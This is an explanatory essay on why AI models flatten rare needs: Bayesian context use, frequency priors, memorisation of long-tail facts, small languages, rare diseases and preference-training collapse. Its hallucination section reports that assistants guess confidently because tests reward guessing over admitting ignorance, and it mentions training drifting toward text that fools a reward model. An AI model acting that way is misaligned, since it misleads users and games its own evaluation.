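Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In the simplest experiment, every training sequence was a run of flips of a new biased coin. Training can't teach the network the bias of the next coin, but it can teach how biases vary from coin to coin. The network then has to estimate each coin's bias from the flips in its context. The training loss has exactly one best predictor, a Bayesian one that starts from the spread of biases and updates after every flip. If biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after $h$ heads in $n$ flips it gives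 heads a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2} = \frac{n}{n+2} \cdot \frac{h}{n} + \frac{2}{n+2} \cdot \frac{1}{2}$$

This is the shrinkage formula again, with $w = n/(n+2)$ because $s$ is twice $t$ for such coins. After eight heads in ten flips, the prediction is 0.75, which is shifted slightly from the coin's own rate of 0.8 toward the group average of 0.5.

The trained network followed this predictor at every bias and length tested. Feder and Urbanke also trained a network only on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. On new coins of those two kinds, its total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than that of the network trained on all biases. This was close to the 2.290 bits that the Bayesian calculation gave for the benefit of knowing the population more precisely. In harder experiments, where the network had to discover hidden structure in each sequence, two layers fell short,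 but eight layers with more training closed most of the gap.

For a user of an assistant, the hidden quantity is a set of facts about her instead of a coin's bias. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a language model's use of context as inference of this kind. If $z$ stands for the hidden facts and $C$ for the context, the prediction is

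$$p(y \mid C) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, C)\, p(z \mid C), \qquad p(z \mid C) \propto p(z)\, p(C \mid z)$$

The prior $p(z)$ comes from everyone else's text, and $p(C \mid z)$ measures how well each possible $z$ explains what this user has written. When the context is empty, only the prior is left. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) gives the example of recommending products to a new customer, where everything the system assumes about her preferences before her first choice comes from the prior. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that training sets the balance between prior and evidence, so a user can't directly reduce the prior's weight.

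Large models follow this scheme only loosely. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the mathematical results hold under stated assumptions and don't show that arbitrary prompts produce Bayesian inference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language models on a range of reasoning problems and found that the models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on their context. The formula is therefore more useful for judging a model than for describing one.

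### When context overrides what pretraining made likely

One way to see the prior at work is to look at word frequency. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, examined open models from four families and found that a model's probability for the next word $v$ splits approximately into two factors:

$$p(v \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(v)^{\lambda} \, L(v)$$

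Here $p_{\text{freq}}(v)$ is how common the word $v$ is in training text, and $L(v)$ is the support it gets from the context. At $\lambda = 1$ frequency counts in full, and at $\lambda = 0$ it doesn't count at all.

Across 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ began high and fell quickly as the text went on. It stayed high in shuffled text, and when two articles were spliced together, it jumped at the join and then fell again. So usable information, not length, reduces the model's reliance on common words. Larger models generally relied on frequency less, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model $\lambda$ dropped below zero, meaning the model penalized common words.

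They also tested the effect of changing $\lambda$. In one arithmetic problem, a small Llama model divided some cookies among four party guests but left out the host. The word "invited", which would have led it to count him, had a probability of 16%, but a comma and "and" were both more likely. When the researchers cut $\lambda$ to 65% of its value, "invited" became the most likely choice and the model answered correctly. On 1,536 such problems, this change removed 14.3% of the model's errors. Each of nine models improved at its best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) had little success with a related method, steering models along a direction that earlier research had linked to relying on the context over learned facts.

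A model's bias towards common tokens such as commas doesn't show that it favours comforting eulogies. A more direct test is to give it examples that contradict what it has learned. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) recounts early experiments in which larger models could follow examples with reversed labels and smaller models couldn't. But according to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), pretraining frequencies continue to affect answers when the prompt asks for something else. Examples in the context can be enough to override them, so the granddaughter has a reason to paste in two old village speeches as well as describing the custom.

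### When context loses

Models can also mishandle information that the user has given them plainly. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested 200 short texts in which one sentence corrects another, such as by moving a meeting from Thursday to Monday. In eight of nine models, the withdrawn day still influenced later predictions. The odds of Thursday against Monday were between about 2 and 10 times as high as in a control text where Thursday was the day of a dinner. The correction hadn't fully replaced the old value, though Monday could still be the likelier prediction. In six of the models, the old value influenced the answer through later words, including the correction itself. A user who corrects a name halfway through a conversation may therefore do better to start again with the right one.

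Post-training seems to make some of these problems worse. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions, which have been trained further to follow requests. It tests their "in-context steerability", the ability to let new information override prior expectations, for example when predicting one person's next answer from her previous ones. Instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate on these tasks in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, which mostly have one right answer, they were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. The paper offers one possible explanation, that instruction-tuning creates expectations too strong for a few examples to shift. The models tested have at most 14 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, so these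 results may not apply to current assistants.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) shows in a controlled experiment how such a loss can arise. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions to train three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. They then explicitly told the models to answer from the other side. The models had followed such instructions well at the start, but the longer the one-sided training went on, the more often they gave the trained side's answer anyway.

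Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. In most of them, the model also failed when asked to pick out which answer expressed the other side. When the researchers trained the models on that recognition task alone, they regained much of the lost steerability, and their default answers mostly stayed the same. Real assistants learn from many objectives at once, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in products, but it does show that having a typical default and being unable to depart from it are separate faults. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default, which is harmless if it changes its suggestions when it learns that the user is vegan.

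### How much evidence a rare need takes

Some flattening follows from the mathematics. With no information about a person, any single answer will fail somebody, and the rarer a need is, the more evidence it takes to make it the best guess. Suppose only one person in 100 wants the 400-word letter. A cue that is right 90% of the time raises the chance from 1% to about 8%, so the short letter is still the better guess. Two such independent cues would raise it to 45%, and three to 88%. A careful friend with only these cues would also guess wrong about the unusual person until the third cue.

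Evidence stops helping if training has ruled out the truth, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. In another of their experiments, Feder and Urbanke trained a network on sequences in which every symbol had two parts that changed independently, as if a playing card's suit and rank each followed its own rules. They then scrambled the labels so that the parts no longer changed independently. They calculated that a loss of 2.24 bits per symbol would remain however long the sequence grew, and after 1,024 symbols the network's loss was 2.31. A language model is trained on such varied text that it probably rules out few human wishes completely. A similar failure seems most likely with unfamiliar dialects and customs.

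Missing information explains a different part of flattening, including the forty people who get the wrong letter and the misjudgement of Clemente. In these cases the system's guess may be the best available, and the remedy is to ask people or let them volunteer the information. A direct request is much stronger evidence than a hint, because hardly anyone who wants 100 words asks for 400. If everyone who wanted 400 words asked for them, and one in 1,000 of those who wanted 100 asked for 400 by mistake, a request for 400 would raise the chance that the person wanted 400 from 1% to about 91%.

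If an assistant consoles the granddaughter after she has asked it not to, we can't blame the mathematics or missing information. The model's pretraining objective would reward making better use of the context than this.

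## Rare facts, small languages and unusual speakers

The granddaughter can rule out consolation in one sentence, but nobody can explain a whole dialect in one sentence. To write in the dialect, an assistant has to learn much of it from training text, where the dialect hardly appears.

Zipf's law, a common model of the long tail in web text, makes the frequency of the $i$-th most common item proportional to $1/i$. In 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 items, the most common item appears about 4,400 times, while each of the rarest 40,000 has an expected count below one half. A system could ignore any one of these rare items with almost no effect on its overall accuracy, but if it ignored them all, it would fail on about 14% of the samples.

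### Why rare cases call for memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed why the usual textbook advice to learn patterns and disregard oddities fails when data have a long tail. Suppose the training text contains a village's word for "grandmother" exactly once. A learner can't tell from one example whether it is a misspelling that will never recur or a word that a few thousand people use every day. The most accurate policy is to memorise it anyway, because memorising a misspelling does little harm, while discarding a real word causes an error whenever somebody uses it.

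Feldman measures memorisation by asking how much a model's answer depends on one training example. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, the score is

$$\Pr[\text{model trained with } i \text{ answers } y_i] - \Pr[\text{model trained without } i \text{ answers } y_i]$$

If a model translates the dialect word correctly 90% of the time after training on that sentence and 5% of the time without it, the score is 0.85.

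His main theorem gives the price of not memorising:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong})$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of an item that appeared exactly once in training. In the Zipf example, about 17% of the samples are items that appear only once. Feldman calculates that a learner that fails to fit them will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate. With ten possible labels, the best possible rate is about 15%.

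The theorem concerns classification and rests on simple assumptions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites experiments on images and text that support the theory, but says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

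In Feldman's model, the learner with the lowest average error keeps the outliers, which counts against the claim that learning from many people must smooth them over. But developers often have reasons to limit memorisation, such as making a model smaller or protecting privacy. For example, the only web page about a village funeral may also name the people who attended it. Feldman's result implies that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most for rare groups.

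Copyright creates a similar conflict. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) limits copying by keeping a model's word probabilities close to those of a second model trained only on openly licensed text. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the models in a pair. It treats strong disagreement between the models as a sign of copied text. A rare fact that only one of them has learned could cause the same disagreement, so the method may also suppress some rare facts.

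### Facts seen once and facts never seen

Even a model that memorised every training example would lack the facts that its training data never contained. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) work out how often a model can be expected to invent such facts. They use birthdays as an example because a birthday can't be worked out from a person's name.

Their calculation uses an estimator from Alan Turing. The share of samples that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, then about 20% of future questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The share of facts seen once therefore mainly measures how much is missing from the training data, and a model may have memorised those birthdays perfectly well.

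For $N$ training examples, a once-seen share of $s$ and 364 wrong dates per person, their theorem says that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With $s = 0.2$ and 100 million examples, the right-hand side is about $0.18 - \delta$. Here $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns and how often things occur. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. The accurate spread of probabilities that makes pretraining fair to minorities therefore leads to errors here. A model that has no information about a birthday spreads its guesses over the calendar, and nearly every guess is wrong.

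*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of invented facts rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of invented facts. N-gram models allow a clean test, but they are far simpler than an assistant.

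An assistant can avoid the error by answering "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues conclude that making things up is inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. They say finished assistants still do it because tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which makes guessing always the better strategy. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake, so that answering raises its expected score only above that level of confidence.

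An assistant whose training data didn't include the village's greeting might put a warm, typical but false one in the eulogy, and the granddaughter could read it out without noticing if she grew up elsewhere. If the assistant tells her it has no information about the custom, she can phone an aunt to ask.

### How much current models remember

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues were among the first to measure how a language model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

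Questions about obscure subjects don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell most on questions that had had many documents, which suggests that the documents caused the difference in accuracy. They extrapolated that a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

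Newer models do much better than that forecast implied, at least on facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts, distinguishing facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but could not produce when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the missing name or date and checked whether it could supply the rest. To test recall, they asked four differently worded questions, two of them with subject and answer reversed, and counted the fact as recalled only if the model got all four right.

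GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The last two rows cover only facts the model had stored.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled straight away | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled after writing out reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

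Most of this model's gap was in recall. Letting it reason before answering narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5, although none of the questions needed more than one step. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the extra text helps a model reach a fact it already holds, as a person might remember a name by thinking about where they last heard it. In line with this, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning models had failed to recall, but at most 20% of the facts the test had classed as not stored.

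These results cover rarely visited Wikipedia pages, but developers tend to favour Wikipedia in their training data, so we can infer little from them about a custom known to 300 people. Small models also lag far behind larger ones. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia alone. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together in the training text, but only 7.4% of all questions. Somebody who runs a small model on her own computer to keep family matters private may therefore give up much rare knowledge.

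Another test measures flattening more directly. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both documented accounts for 52.4% of the questions. For nearly all the rest it gave only one, and it failed outright on 2.4% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were close behind.

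The more the documents favoured one account, the more often models gave only that one. How often the less common account appeared, rather than how well documented the fact was overall, predicted whether a model gave a complete answer. Some of the missing accounts may be mistakes that a model should leave out. But if most web pages describe a region's standard funeral and two describe a village's own version, the same pattern would lead a model to omit the village's.

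Models also differ in how they fail on obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what share of the known facts about a subject a model produced and how accurate its statements were. GPT-5.4 produced fewer of the facts about the least documented subjects than about the best documented ones (34% versus 47%), but its statements about them were more accurate (69% versus 62%). DeepSeek V3.2 produced a smaller share of the facts about obscure subjects and was also less accurate on them than on well-documented ones.

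It's less clear whether a user needs to know the right name for a thing. *ShadowBench* (2026) found that leading models recalled niche subjects well when questions named them (78% of the time in one category) but did much worse when questions only hinted at them. Pan and colleagues tested eight leading models and found no significant difference between questions that named the subject and questions that described it. The two tests use different clues, which could explain the disagreement. If the granddaughter has forgotten the name of a custom, she could try describing it in several ways.

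Even a word that a model has learned can be missing from its output. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), points to the common practice of discarding unlikely tokens before picking one. Suppose a model correctly gives the standard word for "grandmother" a probability of 92% and the dialect word 6%. If the program keeps the likeliest tokens until they add up to at least 90% and discards the rest, it will never write the dialect word.

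### Looking things up

Instead of relying on memory, an assistant can use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and puts them into the context for the model to answer from. One good page can then supply a fact that the model would otherwise need thousands of training documents to learn. Kandpal and colleagues found that with retrieval, accuracy depended less on how often a fact appeared in the training data, but still depended on it to some extent.

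Part of the remaining problem comes from the search program, which can also fail on rare subjects. Many search programs are trained models that turn each question and passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This works well for familiar subjects, but the model may misplace the vector of a question or passage containing a name that was rare in its training data. Older programs such as BM25 match the words themselves, so they can find a name that no model has learned.

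Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the answer appeared somewhere in the top ten passages. On one set of questions, the results were:

| Search method | Rare subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed (vectors) | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| RPDR (vectors, with extra training on rare subjects) | 74.5% | 81.3% |

RPDR generated practice questions about rare subjects and trained a vector search program on the questions whose wording another model could reconstruct from their vectors. This helped most with short names that are easy to confuse, such as those of Popes John X and John XIX. The program still struggled with more complex names, and sending questions about those to BM25, a keyword search method, improved the results further. Much of the failure on rare subjects therefore came from how developers had trained the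 search program, and they could fix it.

But every question in this test had its answer somewhere in Wikipedia. A search for the village greeting would depend on whether someone had put it online and spelled the village's name the way the granddaughter does. If she has a scan of a folklorist's notes, uploading it would probably help more than any improvement to the search program.

### Small languages and dialects

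An AI can get a missing date from a single page, but to write in a language it needs thousands of words and a knowledge of how speakers combine them. Small languages are therefore a hard test of whether AI can meet a local need.

Part of the disadvantage arises before training starts. Developers choose a model's tokens so that common strings in the training text become single tokens. An English word such as "grandmother" may be one token, while a dialect word of the same length may be split into five. A model that gives each correct fragment a probability of 0.8 produces the whole word about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Badhe and colleagues cite research showing severe drops in performance on African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi, where scarce data and complex word forms make the problem worse.

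Models also have trouble with dialects of large languages. According to Badhe and colleagues, models often fail on reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solve reliably in standardised English. Models also do worse on messages in Indian languages when people type them in Latin letters, as many do on their phones. This happens even when the models appear to understand the message, so more vocabulary might not fix the problem.

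Developers have replaced many of the models in these studies, so the reported size of each gap is probably out of date. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that a gap between languages remains.

Many small languages have few written texts but plenty of speakers, so speech recognition may matter more to them than chat. It could also produce the text they lack, by transcribing old recordings. The usual measure of quality is the word error rate:

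$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

If somebody says "turn the kitchen light off" and the recogniser outputs "turn the chicken light", one of the five words is wrong and another is missing, so the word error rate is 40%. For languages that build long words, researchers often count wrong characters instead.

In late 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, an open speech recogniser for well over a thousand languages, including hundreds that no earlier system had covered. It works partly because training on many languages teaches the network to pick out most of the sounds in a new one. Speakers can also add a language by supplying a few transcribed recordings as context, although Meta acknowledges that this doesn't yet match full training. Learning from very many people makes it feasible to recognise a small language,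 because a system trained only on a few recordings from one village would have to learn even basic sounds, such as vowels, from those recordings alone.

An average error rate can hide the failures that matter most locally. If a recogniser gets ten words wrong in a 200-word funeral speech, its error rate is only 5%, but if those ten words are all house names, the transcript is useless for learning the greeting.

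Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser for te reo Māori. It had decades of recordings of native speakers, and it asked the community to read sentences aloud for training data. Building the system themselves let local speakers decide what counted as a correct transcript, including which pronunciations to accept.

The organisation also kept control of the recordings. Under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, it looks after the data for the people who contributed and decides who may use them. Its leaders have argued that a people who lost land to outsiders shouldn't have to buy back their own language as a service.

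Such control can reduce coverage. If every community withheld its recordings, a system like Meta's would have less to learn from, and languages without an organisation like Te Hiku would lose the most. But people may record more, and more freely, for an organisation they trust. A community can also take an openly released model, train it further on new recordings and keep those recordings to itself, which gives it much of the benefit of shared learning without sharing everything.

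### One person's voice

Cerebral palsy, a stroke or motor neurone disease can change someone's speech so much that strangers can't understand it and speech recognisers trained mostly on typical speech can't transcribe it. Each person's needs are individual, since even two people with the same diagnosis may sound quite different.

Engineers can adapt a speech recogniser to such a speaker. She reads phrases from a screen, so each recording comes with its correct text. The engineers then take a recogniser trained on thousands of other people and continue training it on her recordings, often changing only some of its weights. They test it on phrases they kept out of the training. Starting from the general model and limiting how much it changes has much the same effect as shrinkage.

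Google's Project Euphonia adapted speech recognisers to many individual people with speech impairments. In 2021 its researchers found that a few minutes of recordings were often enough for short household commands, and that more people reached a usable error rate with longer recordings. General recognisers have improved since then, so people with mild impairments may now gain less from adaptation.

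Minutes of speech are enough, even though the original training took many thousands of hours, probably because the recogniser has little left to learn. The speaker uses ordinary words in ordinary sentences, which it has already learned from other people, so it has to learn only how her sounds correspond to them. A dialect is harder because its words and grammar may also be new.

Adaptation works less well when it is too demanding for the speaker. Reading aloud for 20 minutes can exhaust someone with a severe impairment, who may also need to make the most recordings. Motor neurone disease also changes the voice over time, so a model that fits well at first may fit badly within months. Corrections during everyday use could keep the model up to date, if correcting it is easier than repeating the command.

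### Diagnosing rare diseases

Medicine has a similar long tail. Each rare disease affects few people, but there are thousands of these diseases. A doctor may practise for decades without seeing a particular one, and then fail to recognise it when a patient has it.

Language models have the same difficulty when they work alone. Badhe and colleagues cite the MIMIC-RD study, in which open models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in patient records even when the prompt described the relevant signs. As in the *MedEinst* tests, the models had the information but failed to connect it with the right disease.

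DeepRare, a system that researchers in China introduced in 2025, tackles this by combining a language model with retrieval. The process has roughly four steps:

1. The system converts a doctor's free-text notes into standard terms for signs and symptoms. If there is genetic data, a separate tool ranks the patient's variants.
2. Other tools search medical literature, disease databases and records of similar cases.
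3. A central language model proposes diagnoses and checks each against the evidence. If none holds up, it searches again.
4. The doctor receives a ranked list, with links to the sources behind each suggestion.

Its developers report that it ranked the correct disease first more often than plain language models and established diagnostic programs did. The design suits rare diseases because one published case report can be enough, provided the search finds it. The links also matter because a doctor who has never seen the disease can't judge the suggestion from experience.

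Tests of this kind use patients with confirmed diagnoses, so they can't show how the system handles a patient whose disease nobody has described yet. Every diagnosis on the ranked list is wrong for her, and the most useful output would be that no known disease fits.

### When there is no record

Some gaps in a model's knowledge that look permanent exist because developers discarded the web pages containing the missing facts. Before training, developers usually run a filter that keeps documents resembling good writing. Pan and colleagues built their test entirely from pages that a standard filter of this kind rejects. A village newsletter with poor spelling could easily be among them. Developers can fix this fairly easily by keeping more of what they collect, though they would also keep more rubbish.

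Other material exists but isn't online. Badhe and colleagues note that models do worse on the history of places whose records were digitised late or unevenly. Scanning and transcription help, although models that correct transcripts of old manuscripts sometimes insert archaic letters from the wrong period.

Beyond that, it becomes hard even to measure how much a model gets right. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles and then checked a random sample. Of the 433 subjects in the sample that Wikipedia doesn't cover, 311 had usable evidence elsewhere on the web. Checks of claims about those subjects confirmed 57.6%, refuted 0.6% and could not settle the other 41.8%. The low share of refuted claims is encouraging, but it may understate the number of errors, because there is usually nothing online to contradict a false claim about an obscure person.

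The granddaughter can find out fairly quickly which of these gaps she faces. She could type the start of a sentence describing the village's funerals and see whether the model completes it correctly, which would suggest that it has stored the custom but doesn't recall it when asked. If that fails, she could let the assistant search, and then try again with the folklorist's notes in the context. If the notes don't mention the greeting either, a larger model won't help. Somebody has to ask the people who still use it, and they may prefer not to share it outside the village.

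## How training on human preferences narrows a model's answers

Preference training mostly affects what a model tends to write, rather than what it has learned. A model may have learned a village's greeting and still never write it. The training usually makes answers better, but it can also make them much more alike.

### From comparisons to a score

A rater reads a request and two answers, then picks the better one. Developers gather many thousands of these choices and usually pool them regardless of who made them.

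The reward model that they train on these choices has to score every possible answer, including those nobody has rated. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a single score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

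Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The process resembles an election, but *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists several differences. In standard voting theory, every voter ranks the same fixed list of candidates, whereas each rater sees only a few of an unlimited number of possible answers. The raters also may not resemble the people who will use the assistant. And an election only has to produce a winner, while a reward model has to score answers that didn't exist when the raters made their choices. Dai and Fleisig argue that research has concentrated almost entirely on predicting scores for new answers and has neglected how to combine the judgments of people who disagree.

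In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of this step and $\pi$ is the assistant in training, the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement counts. Without this penalty, the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. The best possible assistant under this objective is

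$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the assistant to the comparisons directly. It looks for a solution of the same form, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out.

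### How 60 to 40 becomes 98 to 2

Take two eulogies that differ only in their last paragraph. A ends with comfort and B ends plainly, and 60% of raters prefer A. The Bradley-Terry formula reproduces that share when the difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Putting this into the solution above gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

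With $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that first wrote each ending half the time will write the comforting one about 98% of the time after training.

The table shows how often the trained assistant writes A after an even start, for other levels of agreement and other penalties.

| Raters who prefer A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
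| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.999% |

At $\beta = 1$ the assistant reproduces the raters' split, so asking people for comparisons doesn't in itself wipe out the minority view. The loss comes from a weak penalty, which makes the assistant almost certain to give the majority's answer even when the majority's lead is modest.

Developers have a good reason to want a weak penalty. If A gives the correct dose of a medicine and 40% of raters failed to check, training should raise A's share from 60% to 98%. But the formula also treats a difference in taste as if it were a mistake by the minority.

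These figures describe the ideal end point, and real training may stop well short of it. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which preference training made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety when models followed general instructions. They also cite a more recent mathematical result that the KL penalty alone doesn't preserve the starting model's variety.

### Pooling people who disagree

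The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, as if all raters shared the same taste and differed only by chance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when choices also depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count.

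The Borda count is an old voting rule in which a candidate earns a point from a voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. For a reward model, it amounts to the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. This rule can favour an answer that few people like best. Imagine three endings for the eulogy (religious, secular and vaguely spiritual) and 100 raters:

- 40 rank them religious, vague, secular.
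- 40 rank them secular, vague, religious.
- 20 put the vague ending first and split evenly on the other two.

The vague ending beats the religious one by 60 to 40, because the 40 raters who prefer the secular ending vote with the 20 who like the vague one best. It beats the secular ending by the same margin, and the religious and secular endings tie. The vague ending therefore gets an average of 60% of the votes in its comparisons, against 45% for each of the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, and all three endings equally likely before training, the assistant will write the vague ending about 97% of the time, though only 20% of raters liked it best.

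A second example shows how a minority with strong preferences loses. Ten raters give their satisfaction with two endings on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Comforting ending | Plain ending |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 8 raters | 6 | 5 |
| Each of 2 raters | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The plain ending gives more satisfaction on average, but raters record only which ending they prefer, not how strongly, so the comforting ending wins 8 to 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the plain ending will appear in about one in a million eulogies.

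Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little time, but a poor student may miss out on money for college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited data, no method that relies only on comparisons can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction. The two rankings agree in some conditions, for instance when raters' satisfaction is spread around the average in the same way for every answer. But it isn't obvious that average satisfaction is the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the scale in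 the table assumes that one person's 10 is comparable to another's.

The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. To test it, they mixed comparisons where raters chose the more helpful answer with comparisons where raters chose the less harmful one, without telling the model which were which. In one version of the model, the measured share of score variation that came from the text was 0.53 for the mixed data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the two kinds separately. The drop correctly indicated that an unrecorded factor was dividing the raters. The models are from 2023, so the numbers are dated, but the theorems don't depend on the model.

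An assistant given such a warning could ask the granddaughter which ending she wants. A more thorough solution is to record who gives each rating, or to fit a separate reward model to each user.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

Preference training could narrow answers even if all raters had the same taste. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour conventional answers, and call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

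$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $u$ is how good the answer really is, and the second term is a bonus for text that the pretrained model finds likely.

They looked for this bonus in a public dataset in which raters had scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores, and used two large pretrained models to measure how likely each answer was. The more likely answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of 0.07, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance.

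With this bonus in the reward, the best assistant becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

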